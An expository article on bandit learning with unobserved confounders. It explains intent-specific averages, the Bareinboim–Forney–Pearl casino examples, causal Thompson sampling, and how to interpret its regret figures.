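# Correcting for hidden factors behind human choices in bandit learning

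## Bandit learning, hidden factors and three kinds of data

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options in which the learner sees only the reward of the option taken. Examples include choosing an advertisement for each visitor to a website or one of two drugs for each new patient at a clinic. Textbook treatments assume that the learning system makes every choice. But in many places where such a system might be useful, people have been choosing for years, and their choices depend on unrecorded factors, such as a doctor's impression of how sturdy a patient is. An unrecorded factor that affects both the choice and its outcome is an *unobserved confounder*. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl called bandit problems of this kind MABUC (multi-armed bandits with unobserved confounders, or confounded bandits for short). They knew of no earlier bandit method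 that explicitly dealt with such confounders.

### Learning by pulling arms

Bandit learning takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms, each with its own unknown payout rate. The gambler can learn the rates only by playing. In each round, the gambler can pull the arm that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try a different one (exploration), which may cost money now but may also reveal a better arm for the remaining rounds.

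A rule that always exploits can get stuck on a bad arm. Suppose three arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If the worst arm gives a reward on its first two pulls, its estimate rises above 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.5. Further pulls bring the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the learner may never try the better arms. Mixing in some random pulls fixes this but wastes many of those pulls on arms already known to be bad.

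Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, explores more selectively. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true payout rate. Every round, it draws a random value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest value.

The Beta distribution is convenient for win-or-lose rewards because its two parameters work as running counts of wins and losses. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, start every arm at Beta(1,1), which treats every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S wins and F losses, the arm is at Beta(S+1, F+1), so three wins and one loss turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(4,2). The mean of a Beta(α,β) distribution is α/(α+β), here 4/6 or about 0.67, which is a little below the raw success rate of 0.75 because four pulls are not much evidence. Against this arm, an untried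 arm still at Beta(1,1) has a one-in-three chance of producing the higher draw and getting the next pull.

As the counts grow, the distributions narrow, and a poor arm almost never produces the highest draw. Russo and colleagues describe two well-tested arms, one with 600 wins in 1,000 pulls and one with 400, and a third arm with 2 wins in 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have similar estimated payouts, but of the two, only the third has a real chance of being the best arm.

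Researchers score these methods by *regret*, the reward lost by comparison with a stated benchmark. In the ordinary bandit the benchmark is a player who pulls the best arm from the start. If that arm pays μ* on average and the learner pulls arm a_t in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ* − (μ_{a_1} + … + μ_{a_T}).

With the three arms above, each pull of the 0.7 arm adds 0.2 to the regret. A good method's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For their confounded bandits, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl chose a stricter benchmark, a hypothetical player who sees the hidden factors.

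### A drug that only looks better

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl introduce the problem of hidden factors with an example about prescribing drugs. Doctors tend to give an expensive drug A to wealthier patients, who eat better and would often recover anyway, and to avoid giving it to poorer ones. Invented numbers illustrate how much this can distort the record of how well the drug works.

Suppose a clinic treats 100 wealthy and 100 poor patients. The wealthy recover with probability 0.8 and the poor with probability 0.4, whichever of two drugs they take. Doctors give drug A to 90% of the wealthy and 10% of the poor, and drug B to the rest. Of the 100 patients on A, 90 are wealthy and 10 are poor, so 72 + 4 = 76 recover. Of the 100 on B, 10 are wealthy and 90 are poor, so 8 + 36 = 44 recover. The clinic's records therefore show a recovery rate of 76% for A and 44% for B, even though the drugs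 work equally well. A trial that assigned the drugs by coin flip would put equal shares of wealthy and poor patients on each, and both recovery rates would be 60%.

If the records included wealth, an analyst could compare patients of the same wealth, and the gap would disappear. Contextual bandits, which condition on recorded features, do roughly this. But nobody recorded wealth, and more records of the same kind would not help, because a world with no hidden factor, where A really cures 76% of all patients and B cures 44%, would produce exactly the same records.

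### Structural causal models

To keep such cases straight, this literature uses *structural causal models*, a formalism of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model has four parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- the variables that the model explains
- a function for each explained variable, which computes it from other variables
- a probability distribution over the background variables

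In the prescribing case, the background consists of the patient's wealth U and some chance variation. One function gives the doctor's choice, X ← f_X(U, chance), and another gives recovery, Y ← f_Y(X, U, chance). Confounding here means that wealth enters both functions.

An intervention, written do(X = a), replaces f_X with the constant a and leaves everything else unchanged, including the mix of wealthy and poor patients. When we only observe the system, f_X still determines who gets option a.

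The two can rank the options in opposite orders. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where the hidden factor is age, on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 minus a penalty, set here to 0.1. In the records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, since all of them are old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. If the clinic gave everyone the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. Inverse propensity weighting and dynamic programming, two standard methods for evaluating options from past data, both assume there is no hidden factor, and both return a recovery rate of zero for treatment 0.

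### Three averages

An option's mean reward thus has more than one meaning. The *observational average*, E[Y | X=a], is the mean among people who chose option a themselves. The *randomised average*, E[Y | do(a)] or E[Y_a], is the mean when someone assigns a regardless of what people would have chosen.

The third average depends on *intent*, the option a person would take if left alone, recorded before the final choice. In the model, intent is the output of f_X. The *intent-specific average*, E[Y_a | i], is the mean reward of option a among people whose intent was i. To compute it, one runs f_X, records the result i, and then feeds a into f_Y with the background variables unchanged. When a differs from i, the average is counterfactual, because it concerns people who take an option other than the one they intended.

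*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates all three kinds of data with an ice hockey example that uses simple fractions. A player close to the goal shoots only if healthy. The shot goes in only if the player is healthy and the opposing goalkeeper is not. Each of them is healthy with probability 1/2. A coach studies match data that don't record the players' health.

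- Among players near the goal who chose to shoot, half score. All of them are healthy, so only the goalkeeper matters.
- If the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, a quarter would score.
- Among those who chose not to shoot, none would have scored by shooting, since all of them are injured.

Two rules connect the averages. The first is *consistency*: if the final choice matches the intent, nobody has overridden anything, so E[Y_a | a] = E[Y | X=a]. Plain records of what people did therefore supply every intent-specific average in which the person followed their own inclination. The second is that the randomised average blends the intent-specific ones in proportion to how common each intent is:

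E[Y_a] = Σ_i P(i) · E[Y_a | i].

In the hockey case half the players near the goal intend to shoot, and ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = ¼.

With only two options, records and a randomised trial are enough to solve this equation for the one missing term. With three or more, the equation has several unknowns. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore propose collecting the missing averages directly by interrupting people just before they act, recording what they were about to do, and randomising within each group that had the same intent.

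That requires access that not every setting offers. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes passive observation, ordinary randomisation in the style of the statistician Ronald Fisher, and "counterfactual randomization", in which the experimenter changes the value that reaches some later parts of the system while other parts still receive the original. The paper treats the ability to do this as a separate assumption that does not follow from knowing the causal links. In a clinic, the assumption is that someone can learn a doctor's choice before treatment starts and is then free to override it.

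### Bias and lost information

A learner in a confounded bandit can go wrong in two ways. It can introduce bias by treating logged human choices as trial results and attributing the difference between 76% and 44% to the drugs. It can also lose information by randomising and ignoring each person's intent, which gives correct averages for the population but misses what the learner could have inferred about each person.

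In the original prescribing example, the second mistake does no harm because the drugs are equally good for every patient. Suppose instead that the wealthy recover with probability 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B, while the poor, who tolerate A badly, recover with probability 0.3 on A and 0.5 on B. Doctors prescribe exactly as before, and they again intend each drug for half of all patients.

| Case and drug | Observational average | Randomised average | Average if intent was A | Average if intent was B |
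|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal drugs, A | 76% | 60% | 76% | 44% |
| Equal drugs, B | 44% | 60% | 76% | 44% |
| Unequal drugs, A | 84% | 60% | 84% | 36% |
| Unequal drugs, B | 52% | 60% | 68% | 52% |

The randomised column is the same in both cases, so an ordinary trial would give the same results for each. In the second case, however, the doctors' choices help. They cure 68% of patients (84% of the half given A and 52% of the half given B). A system that replaced the doctors and chose one drug based on the trial would cure 60%, whichever drug it chose. So would a system that copied only the doctors' overall proportions, giving half the patients A and half B regardless of the patient. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee warn against this kind of copying. Giving everyone A because of its 84% cure rate in the records would also cure only 60%. Intent is informative even if nobody in the clinic knows that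 wealth is the relevant factor. But it is an imperfect stand-in for wealth, and the clinic could cure 70% if it recorded wealth itself.

Ordinary bandit exploration loses information but avoids the bias. When Thompson sampling picks a drug, the pick depends on past results and on random draws inside the program, so the next patient's wealth can't affect it. Fisher recommended randomisation for the same reason. Farmers of the time tended to put pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective at harvest, and assigning plots at random cut the link between land quality and treatment. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee state the general result as a lemma: once the learner's own policy sets the action, no hidden factor affects both action and reward. This applies only to the learner's own pulls, so an engineer who starts the program off with counts from the doctors' records brings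 the bias back.

The program learns each arm's randomised average from those pulls. In the second case, both arms have a 60% recovery rate, so the program can't improve on that by favouring one. Its regret against the best single arm is zero, but eight fewer patients in every hundred recover than would under the doctors' own choices.

Noting intent does no harm, at least once the averages are known. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that takes intent into account is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because a policy that receives the intent can disregard it. They also show that the two perform equally well when there is no confounding. Confounding alone does not guarantee a gain, however. In the first prescribing case, wealth affects both the prescription and the recovery without changing which drug is better for anyone.

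Schulte and Poupart argue that a learner working from its own experience has no unobserved confounders, because it has access to the causes of its own actions. They conclude that even questions about what would have happened under a different action reduce to ordinary conditional averages. This is right for a program that picks arms from its own random draws, which is why those draws carry no information about the patient. The argument does not apply to people, who often cannot say why they chose as they did. In the casino that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl invented as a test case, for example, the gamblers do not know what draws them to one machine over another. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee also cite neuroscience research suggesting that much of a decision happens below awareness.

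## Two slot machines: acting against one's first choice

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl designed their imaginary casino so that its two slot machines look equally good, both in records of what gamblers choose and in a randomised trial. A gambler can still win three times as often as the other customers by noticing which machine they are about to play and playing the other one.

### The greedy casino

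Call the machines 0 and 1 (the paper labels them M1 and M2). The casino's managers have studied their customers and found that two factors together predict which machine a gambler will play. One is whether the gambler is drunk (D = 1) or sober (D = 0), and the other is whether a machine is blinking (B = 1) or quiet (B = 0). The paper doesn't specify which machine B refers to. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, who retell the story in their 2026 introduction, pair each blinking machine with a quiet one. The numbers make sense on that reading if B describes machine 0 and machine 1 always does the opposite. Drunk gamblers then head for the blinking machine and sober gamblers for the quiet one. In symbols, a gambler's intent is

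X = D ⊕ B,

where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of D and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. Half the gamblers are drunk, machine 0 blinks half the time, and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time. The gamblers don't know that either factor sways them.

The machines have sensors that detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chance of winning to match:

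| | Sober, machine 0 quiet | Sober, machine 0 blinking | Drunk, machine 0 quiet | Drunk, machine 0 blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended machine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payout of machine 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Payout of machine 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every column, the gambler is drawn to the worse machine.

Someone who watches the casino floor sees payouts only from the machines gamblers intended to play. The gamblers who choose machine 0 come in equal numbers from the first and last columns, so E[Y | X=0] = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Those who choose machine 1 come from the middle columns and also win 15% of the time.

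The law requires a payout of at least 30%, so state inspectors run a trial. They recruit gamblers at random and pay them to play a machine picked at random. The four kinds of gambler therefore play machine 0 in equal numbers, and E[Y_0] = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30. E[Y_1] is also 0.30. The casino passes the inspection even though it pays its ordinary customers only 15%, half the legal minimum.

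The remaining averages concern gamblers who play the machine they did not intend to play. Those about to play machine 1 are in the middle columns, where machine 0 pays 0.50 or 0.40, so E[Y_0 | 1] = 0.45. By the same arithmetic, E[Y_1 | 0] = (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45. (One worked example in the 2026 introduction compares this 0.45 with a randomised average of 0.15. That is a misprint for 0.30, the figure in its own payout table.)

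### The intent-based rule

An ordinary bandit method looks for the arm with the highest randomised average, argmax_a E[Y_a]. In the casino both arms have an average of 0.30, and more pulls only confirm the tie. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose a different target. For a person whose intent is i, take the option

argmax_a E[Y_a | i].

They called this the regret decision criterion, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee renamed it the counterfactual decision criterion. A gambler about to play machine 1 has an expected payout of 0.45 on machine 0 and 0.15 on machine 1, so under this rule the gambler should switch. For a gambler about to play machine 0, the payouts are reversed, so that gambler should switch too.

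The payout table is secret, so anyone applying the rule must estimate these averages from data. Records from the casino floor give two of the four, E[Y_0 | 0] and E[Y_1 | 1]. Because there are only two machines, combining these records with the results of the inspectors' trial gives the other two.

Suppose the inspectors send 200 gamblers to machine 0 and 60 of them win. About 100 of the 200 were heading for machine 0 anyway, and the floor records suggest that 15 of these win. The other 45 wins must belong to the 100 gamblers who were heading for machine 1. In general,

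E[Y_0] = P(X=0) · E[Y | X=0] + P(X=1) · E[Y_0 | 1],

and rearranging gives the two-option identity:

E[Y_0 | 1] = (E[Y_0] − E[Y | X=0] · P(X=0)) / P(X=1).

In the casino this is (0.30 − 0.15 · 0.5)/0.5 = (0.30 − 0.075)/0.5 = 0.45, which agrees with the secret table.

This works without any record of past intents, because gamblers on the casino floor do what they intended and only the overall average is needed from the trial. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl made this point in their reply to the paper's conference reviewers. One reviewer had observed that the identity was already known, and they replied that the paper's novelty was in using intent-specific averages to guide repeated decisions and in estimating those averages in a different way.

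"Play machine 0" is good advice for half the gamblers and bad advice for the rest, so acting on the result requires someone, possibly the gambler, to know which machine each gambler was about to play. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, study the same rule for medical treatment and suggest that an algorithm could give a doctor its recommendation for each possible intent. The doctor can then follow the one that matches their plan without disclosing it.

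The identity also requires that both intents occur and that the records and the trial draw on the same population. If the inspectors had recruited their players from the general public instead of the casino, subtracting the casino's records from their results would give a meaningless number. Rare intents magnify errors, because the formula divides by the intent's probability. If only one gambler in twenty intended to play machine 1, an error of 0.01 in the trial's average for machine 0 would move the estimate of E[Y_0 | 1] by 0.2.

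Stensrud and colleagues derive a shortcut that needs even less data. Letting everyone choose differs from sending everyone to machine 0 only in what happens to people who intended to play machine 1. If free choice pays more overall, those people must be better off on machine 1, and if it pays less, they would do better to switch. A person should therefore keep their intent if the average under free choice, E[Y], is at least as high as the randomised average of the *other* option. In the casino, free choice averages 0.15 and each machine's randomised average is 0.30, so both groups should switch. In the earlier prescribing example with unequal drugs, the doctors cured 68% of patients against 60% for either drug alone, so the clinic should follow its doctors whichever drug they intend to prescribe.

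### When the records and the trial disagree

In the first casino, the two machines tie in both the records and the trial. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call their second set of payouts "Paradoxical Switching" because one machine pays more in the records and the other pays more in the trial. Intents arise the same way as in the first casino.

| | Sober, machine 0 quiet | Sober, machine 0 blinking | Drunk, machine 0 quiet | Drunk, machine 0 blinking |
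|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended machine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payout of machine 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Payout of machine 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Gamblers who choose machine 0 win 40% of the time, and those who choose machine 1 win only 15% of the time. Under random assignment, however, machine 1 has a slightly higher win rate, (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.60)/4 = 0.375, compared with (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40)/4 = 0.35 for machine 0.

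The records are misleading because different groups of gamblers played each machine. Gamblers drawn to machine 0 are in the outer columns, where both machines pay well, while those drawn to machine 1 are in the inner columns, where both pay badly. This makes machine 0 look better than it is.

For people who intend to play machine 0, the identity gives E[Y_1 | 0] = (0.375 − 0.15 · 0.5)/0.5 = 0.60, compared with 0.40 if they follow their intent. For people who intend to play machine 1, it gives E[Y_0 | 1] = (0.35 − 0.40 · 0.5)/0.5 = 0.30, compared with 0.15. Both groups should again switch machines, and since they are equally large, reversing every intent earns an average of (0.60 + 0.30)/2 = 0.45.

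With two options, a player who knows only their own intent has four fixed policies to choose from:

| Policy | Greedy casino | Paradoxical switching |
|---|---|---|
| Play the intended machine | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| Always play machine 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Always play machine 1 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Play the other machine | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In each column, the first and last entries have the same sum as the middle two. This always holds because each gambler's intended machine and the other machine are machines 0 and 1 in some order. The payoff from reversing every intent is therefore E[Y_0] + E[Y_1] − E[Y], which anyone can calculate from a trial and the casino's overall payout.

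A reviewer of Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's paper complained that both examples suit the method too neatly. A player could relabel the arms as "follow my intuition" and "go against it", run an ordinary bandit method on those, and quickly learn to pull the second. The reviewer is right about these two tables, but the relabelling fails in other cases. Suppose intent has nothing to do with payouts, half the gamblers intend to play each machine, and machine 0 pays 0.8 on average while machine 1 pays 0.2. Following and opposing intuition then both earn 0.5 on average, and a player with only those two arms cannot settle on machine 0. The intent-based rule keeps a separate average for each combination of intent and machine, so it can learn any of the four policies.

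Another reviewer objected that the problem is just a contextual bandit with intent as the context. In their reply, the three researchers accepted most of this and described conditioning on intent as the essence of their proposal. They claimed to add the distinction between the action someone intends and the action they carry out, and a way to use that distinction to start a bandit method with information from old records.

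### Why the rule can't do worse than a fixed arm

The proof takes one line. Let a* be the best fixed arm, the one with the highest randomised average. Then

Σ_i P(i) · max_a E[Y_a | i] ≥ Σ_i P(i) · E[Y_{a*} | i] = E[Y_{a*}].

The left side is the average reward of the intent-based rule, which picks the best arm for each intent. The inequality holds term by term, because the best arm for a given intent pays at least as much as a* does for that intent. The final equality is the blending formula for the randomised average. The argument holds for any number of arms and any hidden factors. Choosing at random among fixed arms can't beat the intent-based rule either, because a mixture's average reward is no higher than that of its best arm.

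Replacing a* with each person's intended arm gives a second guarantee, that the rule earns at least E[Y], the average reward of people left to choose for themselves. Stensrud and colleagues prove both guarantees for medical treatment, taking recorded patient features into account. They regard the second as important for persuading doctors, because a policy learned from an ordinary trial has no such guarantee. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) extends both guarantees to a series of treatment decisions.

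Both guarantees allow for a tie. If intent is independent of the potential rewards, as it is when there is no confounding, knowing what someone was about to do gives no information about how well they would do on any arm. Then E[Y_a | i] = E[Y_a] for every intent, the same arm is best for everybody, and the rule earns the same as the best fixed arm.

Independence guarantees a tie with the best fixed arm but isn't necessary for one. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, treats intent as one more observation and asks what it is worth. An observation can be related to the reward and still be worth nothing. By the proof above, the two policies tie exactly when a single arm is best for every intent that occurs. If the greedy casino added 0.35 to all of machine 1's payouts, people heading for machine 0 would get 0.80 by switching to machine 1, and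 people heading for machine 1 would get 0.50 by staying, compared with 0.45 on machine 0. Drink and lights would still affect both the choice and the outcome, but machine 1 would be the better choice for everyone.

These results are about the true averages. Stensrud and colleagues point out that a rule estimated from limited data can do worse than the true best rule, and may even do worse than letting people choose for themselves.

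### How much intent reveals

In both of the original casinos, reversal earns as much as a player who knew D and B could earn. The higher payouts in the four columns of the first table are 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40, which average 0.45. In the second they are 0.60, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60, which also average 0.45.

Intent does not fully reveal the hidden factors. A gambler about to play machine 0 might be sober and facing a quiet machine, or drunk and facing a blinking one. But machine 1 is better in both situations, so the gambler doesn't need to know which one applies. Intent is more useful here than either hidden factor alone. In the greedy casino, a player who knew only whether they were drunk could do no better than 0.30, and one who knew only which machine was blinking could reach 0.35. In the second casino, a player who knew either fact alone could do no better than 0.375, the payout of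 the best fixed machine.

A reviewer of the paper by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl remarked that real gamblers could see the lights and would probably know whether they had been drinking. A gambler who used both facts would not need to consider their first choice. The example works only if the player has access to neither fact.

If the two payouts in the last column of the first table are swapped, knowing a gambler's intent is no longer as good as knowing the hidden factors. A drunk gambler facing a blinking machine 0 now wins with probability 0.40 on that machine and 0.20 on machine 1. The gamblers about to play machine 0 therefore include some who should switch and some who should stay. On average they earn 0.25 by staying and 0.35 by switching, so under the rule they all still switch. Those about to play machine 1 earn 0.45 by switching, as before. The rule earns 0.40 overall, compared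 with 0.35 for the best fixed machine and 0.45 for a player who sees the hidden factors.

This matters when interpreting regret measured against a player who sees D and B. In the altered casino, even a learner that knew every intent-specific average perfectly would keep losing 0.05 per round by that measure. In the two original tables its loss can fall to zero, so simulations on those tables show the method at its best.

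### Whose intent, and when

Stensrud and colleagues offer a historical parallel, from outside the casino, for consistently choosing the worse option. It comes from the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century Hungarian physician. Doctors sent women to elite teaching wards when they expected complications, and these women died more often of puerperal fever, an infection after childbirth. They were the most likely to need surgery, and the physicians who operated often came straight from autopsies with unwashed hands. Stensrud and colleagues suggest that the right policy for some groups was full reversal, which meant sending women bound for the elite ward elsewhere and sending the others there instead. The story clearly supports keeping the first group out of the elite ward. Sending the others there is more speculative, but the case is not one of reversal without it, because if every woman was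 safer outside the elite ward, a fixed rule of sending no one there would have been enough.

Applying the rule also requires deciding what counts as a person's intent. People change their minds while they deliberate, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only a person's last choice before an interruption. But a gambler who has heard that reversing their first choice improves their odds might plan from the start to play the machine they would once have avoided. If this plan counts as their intent, reversing it takes them back to the machine that first attracted them, where they win 15% of the time.

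The puzzle goes away because the 0.45 is an average over gamblers whose intents came from drink and blinking lights, as they did when the data were collected. A gambler who has taken the results into account forms an intent differently, so the old averages don't apply to it. Stensrud and colleagues raise the same concern about doctors, who may change how they decide once they know that an algorithm uses their intentions or that a study has contradicted them. They suggest asking doctors what they would have chosen if they had not seen the study. Doctors may find that hard to answer honestly, but it is the right question because the intent has to come from the same process as the intents behind the data.

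Sensing a person's intent directly would avoid the need to ask. Skalnes imagines a computer in a car's steering wheel that detects which way the driver is turning and then makes the final decision about the car's direction. This works if the computer detects the driver's intent correctly and road conditions do not change in the moment before it acts. Most decisions involve no physical movement that a computer could detect, so someone has to ask. Laurendeau and colleagues doubt that the answers will stay informative when an algorithm makes every decision. A person who can't enforce their choice has little reason to think it through, and after being overruled many times may no longer give a reliable answer.

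## Causal Thompson sampling: the algorithm and its first tests

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl built causal Thompson sampling, a version of Thompson sampling that applies the intent-based rule. It uses the casino's records to get the two averages for gamblers who follow their intent, and it learns the other two through play. The researchers tried it on both of their imaginary casinos.

### One round of the algorithm

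The program keeps a separate count of wins and losses for each of the four pairings of intended machine and machine played. Before play starts, it seeds the two pairings where the gambler plays the intended machine with the recorded wins and losses. Consistency justifies this seeding because people on the casino floor played the machines they intended to play. The other two pairings start empty, at Beta(1,1). The pseudocode doesn't specify which pairings receive the records, but the accompanying text does, and Rawat (2026) reads it the same way in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

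In each round, the program then takes these steps:

1. Read the gambler's intent.
2. Look up Q1, the current estimate for playing the other machine given that intent, and Q2, the recorded average for following it.
3. Compute a multiplier, 1 − |Q1 − Q2|.
4. Draw a random payout rate for each machine from the two Beta distributions that belong to this intent.
5. Multiply the draw of the machine with the lower estimate by the multiplier.
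6. Play the machine with the higher result and add the win or loss to the count for that pairing.

Without steps 2, 3 and 5, this would be ordinary Thompson sampling run separately for each intent. The three researchers added the shrinking because the records already provide one side of the comparison, so the program can identify a favourite early. Shrinking the other machine's draw makes the program play the favourite more often from the start.

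Suppose the casino's records show that 100 gamblers chose each machine and 15 of each hundred won. Both seeded pairings then start at Beta(16,86). A gambler walks up to machine 1. The program has already sent six gamblers with this intent to machine 0, and three of them won, so that pairing is at Beta(4,4). Q1 is 0.50 and Q2 is 0.15, which gives a multiplier of 0.65. Machine 0 will usually get a much higher draw, but suppose this time the program draws 0.18 for machine 0 and 0.21 for machine 1. Ordinary Thompson sampling would play machine 1. Here the multiplier reduces the 0.21 to about 0.14, so the program sends the gambler to machine 0. If the gambler wins, that pairing moves to Beta(5,4).

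The two additions matter most at the beginning. With neither, the program has a 50% chance of sending the first gambler to the worse machine. Seeding cuts that chance to about 16%, and seeding plus shrinking cuts it to about 10%.

### How shrinking can stop exploration

The multiplier depends on Q1 but not on how many pulls were used to estimate it. Thompson sampling normally gives a little-tested option a fair chance because the option's distribution is wide, and the shrinking reduces that chance.

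In paradoxical switching, gamblers who intend to play machine 0 win 40% of the time there and would win 60% of the time on machine 1. Suppose the first four that the program sends to machine 1 all lose, which happens about once in 40 times. The distribution for that intent and machine is then Beta(1,5), with a mean of 0.17. If the records are long, the draw for machine 0 is always very close to 0.40. Under ordinary Thompson sampling, the draw for machine 1 would exceed that with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. When machine 1's draw is multiplied by about 0.77, it must be above 0.52 before shrinking, and the probability falls to 2.5%. On average, it now takes 40 gamblers with this intent before the program tries machine 1 again, compared with 13 without the shrinking, and each gambler who stays on machine 0 has a 20-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

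At higher payouts, exploration can stop altogether. Suppose that, in the records, people who follow a certain intent win 80% of the time. If the program takes the mean of Beta(1,1) as its estimate for the untried alternative, Q1 is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.7. Even the highest possible draw, 1, then shrinks to 0.7, below 0.8. With long records, the program will practically never try the alternative, even if the alternative wins every time. Ordinary Thompson sampling would try it on one in five of these people.

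Neither casino could have exposed this problem. The highest average for following one's intent is 0.40 in paradoxical switching and 0.15 in the greedy casino, where the multiplier on the better machine cannot fall below 0.85.

### The simulations

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran 1,000 rounds of play and repeated the whole run 1,000 times for each casino. In every round, the simulation drew the gambler's sobriety and the state of the lights at random, computed the intent from them, and passed the intent to the player without error. They compared three methods:

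- standard Thompson sampling, which ignores intent
- Thompson sampling with intent as context, which keeps separate counts for each intent but starts with all of them empty
- causal Thompson sampling, which adds the seeding and the shrinking

| Method | Greedy casino: mean regret (standard deviation) | Paradoxical switching: mean regret (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150.47 (14.09) | 83.56 (15.75) |
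| Intent as context | 11.03 (15.96) | 13.39 (17.15) |
| Causal | 0.94 (15.39) | 4.71 (17.90) |

In the greedy casino, a wrong choice reduces the payout by 0.30 on average, so a regret of 150 means about 500 wrong choices in 1,000, no better than a coin flip. Using intent as context led to about 37 wrong choices, and the causal method led to about three. Paradoxical switching is harder to learn because the payouts are closer together, with a wrong choice reducing the average payout by only 0.20 or 0.15, depending on the intent.

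The standard deviations are so large beside a mean regret of 0.94 that many runs must have ended with negative regret, as if the player had beaten an oracle. The researchers probably compared the oracle's expected winnings with the player's actual winnings, which include the luck of each play. A player who always picked the right machine would win 450 times in 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1000 · 0.45 · 0.55) ≈ 15.7. For a player who wins 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 14.5, close to the table's 14.09 for the standard method.

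Averaging over 1,000 runs removes most of this luck. The means are accurate to within about 0.5, so the gap of ten between the causal method and intent as context is far too large to be chance (the researchers report t = 14.52). In paradoxical switching, the causal method's standard deviation of 17.90 is larger than the luck of the plays can explain. Some runs must have taken much longer than others to find the right machines. Shrinking after an unlucky start could explain only part of this, because intent as context has no shrinking and its spread is almost as large.

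### The oracle behind the regret figures

The standard method's regret of 150 comes almost entirely from comparing it with an oracle, a player who sees the hidden factors. In the greedy casino, the oracle wins 45% of the time, while a method that ignores intent wins at most 30%. However well it learns, such a method will average at least 0.15 fewer wins per round than the oracle, or 150 fewer over 1,000 rounds.

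The standard method has zero regret in the greedy casino when measured against the best fixed arm, the usual benchmark, because the two machines pay the same. In paradoxical switching, the best fixed arm pays 0.375 and the oracle earns 0.45, so always playing that arm would still leave a regret of 75 against the oracle, compared with the standard method's 83.56. The remaining 8.56 comes from working out which of two nearly equal machines is better. The causal method outperforms every fixed arm, so its regret against the best one is negative, about −149 in the greedy casino and −70 in paradoxical switching.

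*Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) points out that the oracle benchmark departs from the traditional definition of regret. The three researchers who used this benchmark had already acknowledged the difference. They called their version fair because it compares each method with a truly optimal policy, even if nobody could carry that policy out. There is a good case for their version, because the usual measure would give the standard method a perfect score for winning 300 times when 450 wins were available.

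The benchmark makes some statements sound more alarming than they are. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, warn that methods which average out hidden factors may incur "infinite regret", meaning that the loss relative to the oracle keeps growing with the number of rounds. The intent-based rule's loss also keeps growing whenever intent is too imperfect a guide to the hidden factors.

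### Is this only a contextual bandit?

Any method that ignores intent is bound to lose to the oracle here, so comparing the causal method with intent as context is more informative. The conference reviewer who called the problem just a contextual bandit asked why only the causal method was given the casino's records in this comparison. The reviewer argued that intent as context should do at least as well with the same data. The reviewer also suggested a simpler description of the problem, in which someone watches another person gamble and then sits down at the same machines. If both people form their intents in the same way, this is a contextual bandit with the context missing from some of the data.

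In their reply, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl conceded that a contextual bandit method can treat intent as the context, but said their use of old records was new. They added that combining the seeding with the intent-based rule had greatly improved Thompson sampling's performance.

The reply does not explain why the rival method got no records. The published paper's reason is that every player knows the observational averages at the start, but only the "causally-empowered" strategies can use them.

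This is true of standard Thompson sampling. If an engineer gave it long records from paradoxical switching as if they were trial results, it would start with estimates of 0.40 for machine 0 and 0.15 for machine 1. It would then play machine 0 almost every time and earn 0.35 per round. Its regret after 1,000 rounds would be about 100, worse than the 83.56 it had with no records.

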